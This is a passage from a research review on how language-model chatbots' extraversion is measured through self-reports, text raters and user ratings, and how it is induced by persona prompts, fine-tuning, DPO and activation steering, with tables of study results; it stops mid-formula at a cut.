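In November 2026, the psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff published a study in *Scientific Reports* that collected self-ratings and free text, all in German, from seven language models and 70 people. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* summarises the study. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5, Llama-3, Orca 2 and Phi-3. The models and people first rated themselves on the Big Five and self-esteem, then answered open questions about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they typically behave under stress. Each model did this ten times, which gave 70 texts by models and 70 by people.

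The models' self-ratings were fairly stable across repetitions. They described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The university's summary gives no extraversion scores for either group.

Its absence suggests that the models did not describe themselves as much more extroverted than people, but this is weak evidence. With 70 answers from each group, the study would probably miss a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation even if all the answers were independent, and ten answers from the same model are not independent. An average can also hide differences between models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found that GPT-3.5-turbo was extroverted by human standards and GPT-4o was average.

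Next, ten people and six chatbots read the texts and rated their authors. The human raters gave the models' texts higher scores than the human-written ones on every trait the researchers examined, especially emotional stability. Mainz University doesn't say whether extraversion was one of these traits. If it was, the human raters saw the models as more extroverted than the human writers, although the models apparently hadn't described themselves that way.

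Higher scores on every trait may also just reflect a good general impression. The human raters' expectations of chatbots could have affected their ratings, since they correctly identified 83% of the texts as human or AI, mainly from the length of the AI texts and their stilted, technical language. The chatbots identified only 67% correctly, although Gemma and Gemini did about as well as the average person. The chatbots also rated the human authors higher on openness and self-esteem than the human raters did, much as ChatGPT had favoured the Czech writers.

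A computer analysis found that people wrote more about leisure, feelings and relationships, while the models used more time expressions, articles and prepositions. Social words are a common marker of extraversion in word-count research, so a word-count program might well rate the people as more extroverted, even if human readers rated the models higher.

The open answers also differ somewhat from ordinary text because they are longer self-descriptions. A chatbot asked about its hopes for the future has to invent some or decline. A chatbot could describe itself as outgoing in both ratings and an essay, then write reserved replies to everyday requests.

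### People and models answering the same posts

In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) assessed personality from replies to questions on other subjects. They collected open-ended posts from 175 Reddit communities, on topics such as homeschooling, bodybuilding and life on other planets. Six models wrote comments in reply to some of the posts, and the researchers compared these with more than 11,000 comments by Reddit users. A classifier trained on Reddit discussions scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to show a high level of a trait.

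The table shows the range of the models' average scores across two temperature settings. It gives differences from people in standard deviations of the human comments' scores. It leaves out conscientiousness, which Sotto Porat and Rabinovich considered too hard to infer from text.

| Trait | People: mean (SD) | Models: lowest to highest mean | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.491 (0.079) | 0.480 to 0.497 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
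| Openness | 0.425 (0.061) | 0.440 to 0.484 | +0.2 to +1.0 |
| Agreeableness | 0.309 (0.066) | 0.330 to 0.419 | +0.3 to +1.7 |
| Neuroticism | 0.512 (0.080) | 0.426 to 0.518 | −1.1 to +0.1 |

All six models scored very close to the human average on extraversion. They were all more agreeable than people, some only a little (Claude Sonnet 4) and some a lot (Llama 3.3 70B). Five were less neurotic than people, while Claude scored slightly above the human average. Temperature made almost no difference.

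These results don't cleanly measure the default persona, because the prompt asked each model to "behave like several social media users" and to make the comments diverse. A model that imitates ordinary Reddit users well should score like them, whatever its default. But the imitation wasn't perfect, since many comments began with phrases like "I'm so glad you shared this" and the models' agreeableness showed. A strongly extroverted default would probably have shown too, if the classifier could detect it.

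The comparison between people and models depends on what the classifier measures. To check this, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich looked at which communities scored highest and lowest. Among human users, the least extroverted comments came from communities about books, poetry, journaling, meditation and obsessive-compulsive disorder. This is plausible, but a classifier that mostly detects topics would probably give the same result. Using the same posts for people and models prevents differences in topic from creating a false gap in extraversion. But if the score depends mostly on topic, this design would also hide a real gap.

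### Raters that missed an extroverted agent

One way to test a rater is to give it text from agents with known, opposite instructions. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) used GPT-4o mini to build two agents that explain Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach", one prompted to be introverted and the other extroverted. Both answered questions from a bank of 94. The extroverted agent wrote longer answers on average and used emojis in every conversation.

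Google's Gemini then labelled each answer "introvert" or "extrovert". Its instructions defined extroverts as sociable, talkative, assertive and active. It labelled both agents mostly as introverts, and gave the extroverted agent the "extrovert" label only slightly more often than the other. The most common reason it gave was some version of "detailed explanation", along with terms like "analytical" and "prefers written". These would fit almost anyone who explains a poem in writing, so the labels seem to reflect the task rather than the agents' personalities.

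The prompts contributed to the problem. Both described the agent as a "friendly poetry expert", which may be why "friendly" featured more prominently in Gemini's reasons for the introverted agent than for the extroverted one. Gemini also had to choose between two labels and could not answer that the text was neutral.

The trained classifier did worse. It gave both agents low extraversion scores, and the extroverted agent scored lower than the introverted one. Jayakumar and colleagues attribute the low scores to the classifier's training data, a collection of Reddit comments called PANDORA, which has 7,134 introverts and only 1,920 extroverts. On such data, a program that called everyone an introvert would be right 79% of the time. Accuracy alone can therefore be misleading, and Harbison and Goel also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

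$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. For the program that always answers "introvert", both are 0.79, so kappa is 0.

The imbalance could explain why both agents scored low, but not why the extroverted one scored lower. The way the scores are calculated might explain that. The classifier's five trait scores always add up to 1, so a large rise in one trait can lower the scores of the others. Suppose all five traits start with a strength of 1, which gives extraversion a score of 0.20. If the strength of extraversion then rises to 1.2 and that of openness to 3, the extraversion score falls to 1.2 / 7.2, or 0.17, even though the text has become more extroverted. The extroverted agent did score highest on openness, but nobody has tested whether this caused the reversal.

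The topic may also have contributed. Both agents wrote only about a poem, and books and poetry were among the least extroverted topics on Reddit in Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's data.

In a preliminary assessment, a linguistic expert found the agent's intended personality evident in most conversations, from cues such as emojis and an enthusiastic "Yes!", although some answers had no such cues. So the automatic raters missed cues that a human reader could see.

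This test used only one poem and one judge model, and newer judges may do better. But an evaluator can easily run the same check before rating a default persona. The rater scores answers to the same questions from three versions of a chatbot: one prompted to be introverted, one prompted to be extroverted and one with no persona. If the rater can't tell the first two apart, its score for the third is meaningless. The evaluator also needs human answers to the same questions to compare the default with people, because the other two versions only show where it falls between the two personas.

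### When users supply the words

All of these raters look for a trait that psychologists defined in people. Researchers can instead collect the words that users choose to describe a chatbot, have many people rate how well each word fits, and see which words go together. In 2024, Kovačević, Holz and colleagues did this for a chatbot based on GPT-3 and found that human personality models did not fully transfer. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists their eight dimensions as decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience.

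None of these is extraversion, although vibrancy and engagement sound related to it. Assertiveness is a facet of extraversion in people, but *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) lists "assertive" and "confident" under serviceability, along with "efficient", "logical" and "precise". Users apparently saw an assertive chatbot as competent rather than outgoing.

An earlier study, *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020), found ten personality dimensions in 744 people's ratings of voice assistants. Most of the dimensions were clearly desirable or undesirable, which suggests that users judge an assistant largely by how well it serves them.

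Dregger and colleagues reached a similar result with full statements instead of single words. They had users rate chatbots that recommended films or helped to identify phishing emails, and extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension in either experiment. The facet they call positive energy, with items such as "The system has a motivating effect", grouped with agreeableness instead. Chatbots' self-ratings show the same overlap between warmth and extraversion.

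Dregger and colleagues also had users rate the phishing assistant with the 30-item short form of the BFI-2. Cronbach's alpha for extraversion was only 0.25. The full BFI-2 reaches 0.88 when people rate themselves, and halving the number of items should lower that only to about 0.79 by the reliability formula above. So extraversion items that correlate when people rate themselves barely correlated when users rated this chatbot.

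Dregger and colleagues argue that extraversion fits chatbots poorly because chatbots rarely start conversations and users don't want them to have their own agenda. But their experiments varied humour and artificiality, not extraversion. If all the chatbots were about equally outgoing, extraversion would be unlikely to emerge as a dimension in the ratings. Chatbots that start conversations might also give users more to judge extraversion by.

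### Whether text and self-report agree

Chatbots mostly score as more agreeable and emotionally stable than people, whether judged by their text or their self-reports. For extraversion, whether the two measures match depends on which self-reports we use. The average scores in the Reddit study match the self-reports of GPT-4o and GPT-5. They fit less well with those of the 25 newer models that Contreras tested, and badly with those of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 13B, which were clearly extroverted by human standards. These studies used different models, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between them.

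If the two methods measure the same thing, models that describe themselves as more extroverted should also write more extroverted text. Agreement on an average would not show this. Contreras provides the closest test, using boldness, a trait related to the assertive side of extraversion. The correlation between models' descriptions of their own boldness and outside raters' judgments of it was close to zero. Poor raters could produce such a result, but these raters were not poor at judging every trait. People's ratings of guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, correlated at 0.63 with those of judge models.

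Chatbots' writing gives little sign that they are strongly extroverted by default, and their self-reports do not reliably show which ones will come across as bold. The Mainz researchers have both self-ratings and observer ratings of the same seven models. Comparing each model's two extraversion ratings would test more directly whether self-reports match how extroverted a chatbot seems.

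## Prompting a model to be introverted or extroverted

One or two sentences of instruction at the start of a conversation are usually enough to make a large chatbot describe itself as strongly introverted or extroverted. It is harder to make the chatbot moderately introverted, set several traits at once, or maintain the persona when a user challenges it.

### Four ways to write a persona

Researchers have mostly used four kinds of persona prompt. These invented examples all ask for an introvert:

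| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | You have low extraversion. |
| Description | You like quiet evenings at home, and you let other people start conversations. |
| Number | Your extraversion is 20 out of 100. |
| Graded adjectives | You are very silent, very timid and very unassertive. |

A label such as "low extroversion" is quick to write but doesn't specify what "low" means. A description gives more detail. For each MBTI type, La Cava and Tagarelli told the model that it was a human of that type, then listed the type's strengths, typical careers, behaviour under stress and other characteristics.

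Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BIG5-CHAT* that researchers often take the personality descriptions in their prompts from the same questionnaires they use to measure the result. If the prompt is "You are the life of the party" and a questionnaire item is "Am the life of the party", a high rating only shows that the model can repeat what it has just read.

Graded adjectives give more control over the strength of the persona. Serapio-García and colleagues adapted a list by Lewis Goldberg, the creator of the IPIP-NEO, of adjectives that mark the two ends of each Big Five trait. Their version has 52 pairs, nine of them for extraversion: silent and talkative, introverted and extraverted, timid and bold, unassertive and assertive, inactive and active, unenergetic and energetic, unadventurous and adventurous, unfriendly and friendly, gloomy and cheerful. Adding words like "a bit" and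 "extremely" turns each pair into nine levels:

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

With seven of the pairs, the full descriptions at the two ends are:

- **Level 1:** I'm extremely introverted, extremely unenergetic, extremely silent, extremely timid, extremely inactive, extremely unassertive and extremely unadventurous.
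- **Level 9:** I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative, extremely bold, extremely active, extremely assertive and extremely adventurous.

The prompt also contains a short biography and an instruction to respond in a way that matches the description.

Serapio-García and colleagues use these seven pairs in their published sample prompts, leaving out "friendly" and "cheerful". That is sensible for a chatbot, because an introvert doesn't have to be unfriendly or gloomy, and few users would want a chatbot that is.

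### Checking the questionnaires on simulated characters

To check reliability and validity, Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies, five versions of the instruction and five versions of the answer scale into 1,250 simulated profiles. Each of the 18 models answered 419 items as each profile, which gave about 524,000 answers per model.

Six of the models were base models and 12 were instruction-tuned. This table shows some of the results. The second column of numbers is the correlation between matching traits on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, and the third is how much that correlation exceeds the one between non-matching traits. Both are averages over the five traits.

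| Model | Cronbach's alpha for extraversion | Matching traits | Margin over non-matching traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B (instruction-tuned) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B (base) | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (instruction-tuned) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (instruction-tuned) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
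| GPT-4o (instruction-tuned) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. The base models failed at every size, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an alpha of 0.01 for extraversion. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat 13B gave very consistent answers but missed the required margin of 0.40, because their scores on different traits rose and fell together too much.

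To test criterion validity, the researchers compared the models' extroversion scores with their scores on a questionnaire about positive and negative emotions. In people, extroversion goes with more positive emotion and somewhat less negative emotion. Most instruction-tuned models reproduced this pattern, but Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct reproduced it poorly.

Sühr and colleagues objected that high reliability doesn't show whether the items form the expected traits. Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory check of this on four models. They used the data to determine which items belonged together, calculated an extraversion score from that grouping and correlated it with the official score. The correlation was 0.84 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.73 for Mixtral, but only 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. So GPT-4o's extraversion items did not group quite as they do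 in people, despite their high reliability (alpha of 0.97).

Every prompt in these tests told the model to answer as the person in a biography, so the differences in scores came from changes in the prompt. GPT-4o's high correlation between the two questionnaires means that profiles with higher extraversion scores on one usually had higher scores on the other. The correlation would be exactly the same if both questionnaires overstated its extraversion by a full point for every profile. The results are therefore a good reason to trust comparisons between personas, but a much weaker reason to trust the default score GPT-4o gets without a biography.

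### How far the scores move

Serapio-García and colleagues then wrote prompts for all nine levels of each trait and combined each level with the 50 biographies. The 12 instruction-tuned models took the 300-item IPIP-NEO under every prompt. In a second experiment, the researchers set all five traits at once, each to level 1 or level 9, which gives 32 combinations. These are the median extraversion scores from the first experiment, with the shift from the second in the last column:

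| Model | Level 1 | Level 9 | Shift, extraversion alone | Shift, all five traits set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 1.67 | 4.12 | 2.45 | 1.06 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 1.15 | 4.70 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 1.15 | 4.72 | 3.57 | 3.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 | 4.98 | 3.91 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1.32 | 3.87 | 2.55 | 1.93 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 1.20 | 4.60 | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1.07 | 4.72 | 3.65 | 2.80 |
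| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.32 | 3.10 | 0.78 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.16 | 4.40 | 3.24 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.38 | 4.43 | 3.05 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | 4.64 | 3.59 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 4.90 | 3.88 | 3.34 |

There are two gaps because the published figures for Mistral and Mixtral are identical to those for two of the Llama 2 models, which looks like a copying error.

The largest possible shift in a trait score is 4.00, from 1 to 5. Averaged over all five traits, Flan-PaLM 540B came closest with a shift of 3.67, and Mistral 7B Instruct had the smallest, 0.78. Mistral's rank correlation between the prompted level and the extraversion score was still 0.80. A rank correlation measures only whether higher levels give higher scores, not by how much, so it can't show on its own that a persona is strong enough to notice.

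Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one at a time for every model with usable figures. GPT-4o's average shift across traits fell from 3.54 to 2.52. Some combinations of traits produce conflicting descriptions. For example, a prompt for a calm introvert would describe the character as both extremely timid and extremely at ease.

This reduced the shift in extraversion less than the shifts in the other traits. GPT-4o's extraversion shift fell by 0.54, compared with an average of 1.15 for the other four traits. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that this is because extraversion is the most commonly understood trait and people have an especially broad vocabulary for it. They didn't test this explanation, but the result is useful for anyone who wants to make a chatbot introverted while keeping its default conscientiousness and calm.

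### The same prompt in generated posts

To see whether the prompts also changed how the models write, Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 2,250 descriptions to generate social media posts with Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral and GPT-4o. They asked for 100 posts per description from Flan-PaLM and 500 from each of the others, on topics such as work, friends and free time. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates, then estimated the writer's personality from the posts.

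For extraversion, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the program's estimate was 0.76 for Flan-PaLM, 0.83 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.85 for Llama 2. Questionnaire scores also correlated with the estimates, with an average correlation of 0.67 across all traits and models, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This shows that the prompts affected the writing as well as the ratings. But the higher correlation doesn't mean that questionnaires reveal more about models than about people, because the same prompt drove both of the model's measures. The phrase "extremely talkative" can raise the test score and also produce posts about nights out. People answer questionnaires and write posts on different occasions, without being given a description to follow.

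A stricter test would compare characters at the same level, such as the 50 at level 3, who have the same adjectives but different biographies. If those with higher questionnaire scores also wrote more extroverted posts, the questionnaire would be measuring something beyond the adjectives. The researchers have released their data, so others could check this without running the models again.

The published sample posts also suggest that prompting for introversion changed other traits. Flan-PaLM's introvert hopes to get out of a friend's birthday party because there are too many people, which fits the prompt. But the same character complains about depression medication and says that loud people make them more anxious, both signs of neuroticism. The extrovert has a hangover and is hiding several girlfriends from his wife. The researchers picked the highest-scoring samples, so typical posts are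 probably milder. Still, a developer should test an introverted chatbot for neuroticism as well as extraversion.

### Does a longer description help?

In *Personalities at Play*, Samadi and Nixon (2026) compared a plain label with two richer prompts. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 that they were working in a team with peers, and assigned them a high or low level of each Big Five trait. The second prompt added a definition of each trait, and the third also added each trait's six facets. Each model took the 44-item BFI five times for each of the 32 combinations of trait levels.

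Extraversion responded most strongly of the five traits, averaging 1.66 when the prompt set it low and 4.86 when it set it high. Averaging the four models' scores for each kind of prompt gives:

| Prompt | Low extraversion | High extraversion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1.67 | 4.91 | 3.24 |
| Label and definition | 1.68 | 4.85 | 3.17 |
| Label, definition and facets | 1.65 | 4.82 | 3.17 |

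The richer prompts made almost no difference, and the plain label produced the widest gap between the high and low conditions. These averages are better evidence than the significance test that Samadi and Nixon emphasise (p = 0.90). That test pooled the two conditions, so it could have shown no difference even if richer prompts had moved the high and low scores much further apart. A second test, which allowed for this, showed a significant but very small effect.

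Moderate personas are an exception. When Grok-3 was asked for medium extraversion with only a label, it scored 4.00, which is clearly extroverted compared with either the scale's midpoint or human norms. Adding the definition lowered the score to 3.77, and adding the facets lowered it to 3.51. These scores come from only five runs per prompt, but it makes sense that a model needs more explanation to score in the middle of a scale than at the end.

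The extraversion scores in this study may not be exactly comparable with other BFI scores, because the researchers seem to have counted one of the BFI's eight extraversion items as openness. Grok-3's default extraversion score was 3.857 in all five runs, which is a possible average of seven whole-number ratings (27 / 7) but not of eight. The openness scores also fit 11 items instead of the BFI's ten. The prompts shifted extraversion by three points, so this hardly affects the comparison between them.

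Samadi and Nixon also placed extroverted agents in 20 real student discussions, using GPT-4o mini. The agents decided whether to speak as they read each new message. Agents with high extraversion and medium levels of the other traits spoke 2,004 times, compared with 1,352 to 1,635 times for agents with one of the other traits set high. Their messages were slightly shorter, averaging 26.6 words compared with about 28 to 29 for the other agents. Differences in wording were generally subtle, although extraversion was the easiest trait to detect. Part of the difference in talkativeness may come from the program around the model, because the program's rules for when to speak depended on the assigned personality. The study also had no introverted agent for comparison.

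### Is introversion harder to induce?

If assistant training makes chatbots sociable, we might expect them to resist an introverted persona. La Cava and Tagarelli's results seem to support this at first. They asked 12 open models to play each of the 16 MBTI types, ran the test 30 times per type and counted how often the result matched. At a temperature close to 0, these were the proportions:

| Model | Correct type |
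|---|---|
| SOLAR | 78.5% |
| Dolphin | 65.4% |
| NeuralChat | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.7% |
| Phi-3 | 29.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.3% |
| Falcon | 19.0% |
| Gemma | 18.8% |
| Mistral, Mixtral, Vicuna, Llama 2 7B | 6.2% each |

Mistral always came out as ESFJ and Vicuna as ENFJ, so both remained extraverts even when the prompt described an introvert. Each therefore matched only one prompt in 16, or 6.25%. La Cava and Tagarelli call models that keep their own traits "closed-minded". Adding a suitable profession to the prompt mostly helped models that already followed the personality prompt.

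But difficulty with introversion only partly explains these models' failures. Mixtral alternated between INFJ and ENFJ about equally whatever type the prompt asked for, so its answers didn't follow prompts for extraverts either. A correct match also requires all four letters, so a model could get the I right and still fail on another letter.

The Big Five part of the study doesn't test introversion, because the prompts only asked for high levels of each trait. Its results do hint that some models failed because they never received the persona. At the lower temperature, the prompts changed Mistral's and Mixtral's scores by exactly 0.0% on all five traits. If the models had received the persona but not adopted it, at least one score would probably have shifted a little. The researchers put the persona in a system message, and software that failed to pass this message on would leave the scores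 unchanged. When Serapio-García and colleagues put the description directly before each item, Mixtral's extraversion ranged from 1.16 to 4.40.

Their other results are strong evidence that models are not generally hard to make introverted. In 11 of the 12 models, level 1 brought the score closer to the bottom of the scale than level 9 brought it to the top. GPT-4o, for example, ended 0.02 points from the introverted extreme and 0.10 from the extroverted one. The only exception was Flan-PaLM 540B, which came very close to both extremes.

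Samadi and Nixon found the opposite pattern, with low scores stopping further from the end of the scale than high ones. The wording may explain this, since their prompts asked for "low" extraversion, not "extremely low". But if we measure from each model's default, their introverted personas moved further in three of the four models. These scores are for the plain label, and the default is the score with the team setting but no assigned personality:

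| Model | Introverted | Default | Extroverted | Shift down | Shift up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.92 | 3.31 | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.70 | 3.80 | 4.79 | 2.10 | 0.99 |
| Grok-3 | 1.69 | 3.86 | 5.00 | 2.17 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.36 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 3.30 | 0.34 |

Gemini's default extroversion score was already so high that the extroverted prompt had little room to raise it. La Cava and Tagarelli use percentage increases, which also make a model with a high default look unresponsive, even if it reaches the maximum.

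The average introverted score of 1.66 is 1.69 standard deviations below the human mean in the cooperation study, lower than about 95% of people. That is already very introverted, and large models may more often overdo the persona than underplay it.

A model may also lose its assigned persona as a conversation goes on. Samadi and Nixon cite 2025 research by Bhandari and colleagues in which models drifted from their assigned personas over several turns and returned to their defaults, which included low extraversion. If this is typical, an extroverted persona could be harder to maintain than an introverted one. A questionnaire given only at the start of a conversation would not detect this drift.

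### Training on dialogue

A prompt describes a personality, while training can show the model how people with that personality write. Li and colleagues started from 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with Big Five scores and trained a separate "expert" version of Llama 3 8B for each trait. They then used the experts to influence another model as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. At every step, they added the two models' raw scores for each possible next token:

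$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

The larger *γ* is, the more the expert affects the choice of words. This method produced BIG5-CHAT, a collection of 100,000 short dialogues. Each trait has 20,000 dialogues, half at a high level of the trait and half at a low level.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on these dialogues in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the sample replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer a reply at the right level of the trait over one at the opposite level. They compared both with an instruction in the prompt and, for the larger model, with a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. Here are the extraversion scores:

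| Model and method | BFI, low | BFI, high | IPIP-NEO, low | IPIP-NEO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, instruction | 1.9 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 8B, fine-tuning | 2.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 8B, DPO | 2.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 70B, instruction | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 70B, ten examples | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 70B, fine-tuning | 1.2 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 70B, DPO | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting. For extraversion, training did better in the larger model, but only at the introverted end and by at most half a point. In the smaller model, training made the introverted persona weaker on the BFI. The trained models also received a prompt naming the trait and its level, so the comparison is between prompting alone and prompting plus training.

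More extreme scores are a questionable goal anyway, since a BFI score of 1.0 requires the most introverted answer to every item. A better argument for training is that it might make the persona more realistic. Fine-tuning brought the correlations between a model's traits closer to those in human data than prompting did. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise high and low levels of each trait in the Facebook posts. It identified the intended level of extraversion in 80% of posts by the experts but only 56% of posts by a prompted GPT-4o mini, compared with about 50% for guessing.

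This comparison favours the experts, because they and the classifier learned from the same collection of posts. The classifier also classified 93% of people's posts correctly, which is surprising given how little stable evidence of personality Harbison and Goel found in Facebook statuses. It may be relying on features of this dataset that readers wouldn't see as extroversion.

*Extroversion or Introversion?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with three kinds of training on models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. It measured how much each method changed a trait's share of the points on an MBTI questionnaire. For Llama 2 13B, a system prompt moved the target traits by an average of 22 percentage points, and fine-tuning on 2,500 examples per trait moved them by 15. Reinforcement learning generally had less effect than fine-tuning, and further training on ordinary text by people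 of the target type had the least. Training has a clearer advantage when someone tries to change the persona.

Chen and colleagues then requested the opposite trait in a user message. In Qwen 7B, this request overrode a persona set by the system prompt for seven of the eight MBTI traits. It overrode a persona from fine-tuning for four traits, and a persona from both methods for only one. The researchers don't give separate results for introversion, and newer models may follow system prompts more firmly. But the order of the results is plausible, since a user can contradict an instruction more easily than undo training.

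Training therefore makes sense for a product with one fixed character that users will try to talk out of its role. It requires example dialogues, computing power and access to the model's weights or a company's fine-tuning service. It may also change how the model performs on other tasks. If a persona only has to be recognisable, training takes a lot of work and improves little on a prompt.

### Continuous control and steering

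Some applications, such as a game with dozens of characters or a chatbot with a sociability slider, need degrees of introversion. A developer can write a number into the prompt, but models don't always interpret numbers as intended. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) instead uses a small network to convert five scores from 0 to 100 into 64 vectors, which the language model receives before the conversation as if they were words. The network learns from two tasks: producing dialogue that fits the scores and answering questionnaires as a person with those scores would. A second training stage uses DPO to make the conversation more natural while keeping the personality close to its target.

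They compared this with numerical prompts, with two other trained methods called PsychAdapter and DPG, and with steering. Steering changes the model's internal activity directly. If *v* is the direction that separates extroverted from introverted activations, the developer adds a multiple of it while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive *α* should make the text more extroverted and a negative one more introverted.

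In one test, two agents with different random profiles talked for ten turns, on topics such as making friends and social events for extraversion. People then judged which agent showed more of the trait and how natural the dialogue was. In another, the models took questionnaires, and the researchers measured how far the resulting scores were from the targets. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with all five traits combined:

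| Method | Agents identified correctly | Naturalness (0–100) | Questionnaire error (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 | 20.7 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2% | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 69.9% | 66.2 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 10.5 |

Steering, PsychAdapter and DPG did no better on the questionnaire than always answering with the midpoint, which would give an error of about 28.9. On a five-point scale, the error is about 0.83 for the numerical prompt, roughly one standard deviation of human scores, and 0.42 for FATE-5. A developer who used a numerical prompt to ask for a mild introvert could easily get an average character or an extreme one.

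FATE-5's advantage is less clear in conversation. People identified the right agent 5.4 percentage points more often with FATE-5 than with the prompt, but this difference could be due to chance, since the 984 ratings were split across five methods, or about 200 each. The raters also found the prompted dialogue more natural. When Cho and colleagues used language models as additional judges, the difference in trait accuracy was larger, 75.3% against 63.7%.

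The questionnaire results need some caution too, because FATE-5 was trained to answer the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, and the other methods were not. The researchers tested it on different questionnaires, but one of them was the BFI-2, a revision of the BFI. The questionnaire training did matter for dialogue. When FATE-5 was trained without it, the language-model judges identified the right agent only 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

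Steering made the agents easy to tell apart but badly damaged the dialogue. The language-model judges gave it a naturalness score of 2.6 out of 100 on Llama 3 8B, and 21.6 on the best of the three models. A smaller *α* would probably make the text more natural and the personality weaker. Cho and colleagues developed a competing method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for steering. Their comparison covers only models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and doesn't separate extraversion from the other traits.

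On this evidence, steering is more useful for studying how a model represents extraversion than for building a chatbot. It doesn't require retraining, but it requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial chatbots. FATE-5 needs similar access as well as training, and is worth considering when an application needs many personas with precise trait levels.

A developer who needs only one moderate introvert can instead calibrate a prompt by giving the chatbot the BFI-2 at each of the nine adjective levels and choosing the level that scores closest to the target. For example, the target might be 2.43, which is one standard deviation below the mean in Soto and John's internet norm (3.23 − 0.80). If the chatbot scores 1.9 at level 3 and 2.5 at level 4, the developer should use level 4, "a bit introverted".

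## Checking test scores against behaviour

A prompt can move a chatbot's extraversion score from one end of the scale to the other and change the posts it writes on request. Neither result shows how the chatbot will act when its task isn't to describe or portray a character. Researchers have therefore given models other tasks, such as playing a card game or debating science questions, and found that their behaviour often doesn't match their scores. Extraversion prompts more reliably change how much a model writes than what it decides.

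Psychologists trust personality questionnaires partly because the scores predict life outcomes. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies that link Big Five scores to divorce, occupational attainment and mortality. But specific behaviours are harder to predict. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20 in people, so it would be unfair to expect a much stronger one in a language model.

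### What a fair test needs

An evaluator testing whether an introverted persona makes an agent less inclined to take charge should write down the expected result beforehand, for example that the agent will less often be the first to propose a plan. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any difference afterwards. If the agent made fewer but longer proposals, one reader could call that introverted and another extroverted.

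The task shouldn't repeat the wording of the questionnaire or the prompt. "You are very silent" is practically an instruction to write less, so a lower word count only shows that the model followed it. If the model also let others choose the topic, that would be more informative, because the prompt doesn't mention topics.

The evaluator also needs an unprompted control, the same model doing the same task with no persona. If an introverted and an extroverted agent behave differently, only the control can show which has moved away from the default.

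Finally, the evaluator should compare the size of the effect with the human one. If a trait and a behaviour correlate at *r* in people, then someone whose trait score is Δ*z* standard deviations lower should differ in behaviour by about

$$r \times \Delta z$$

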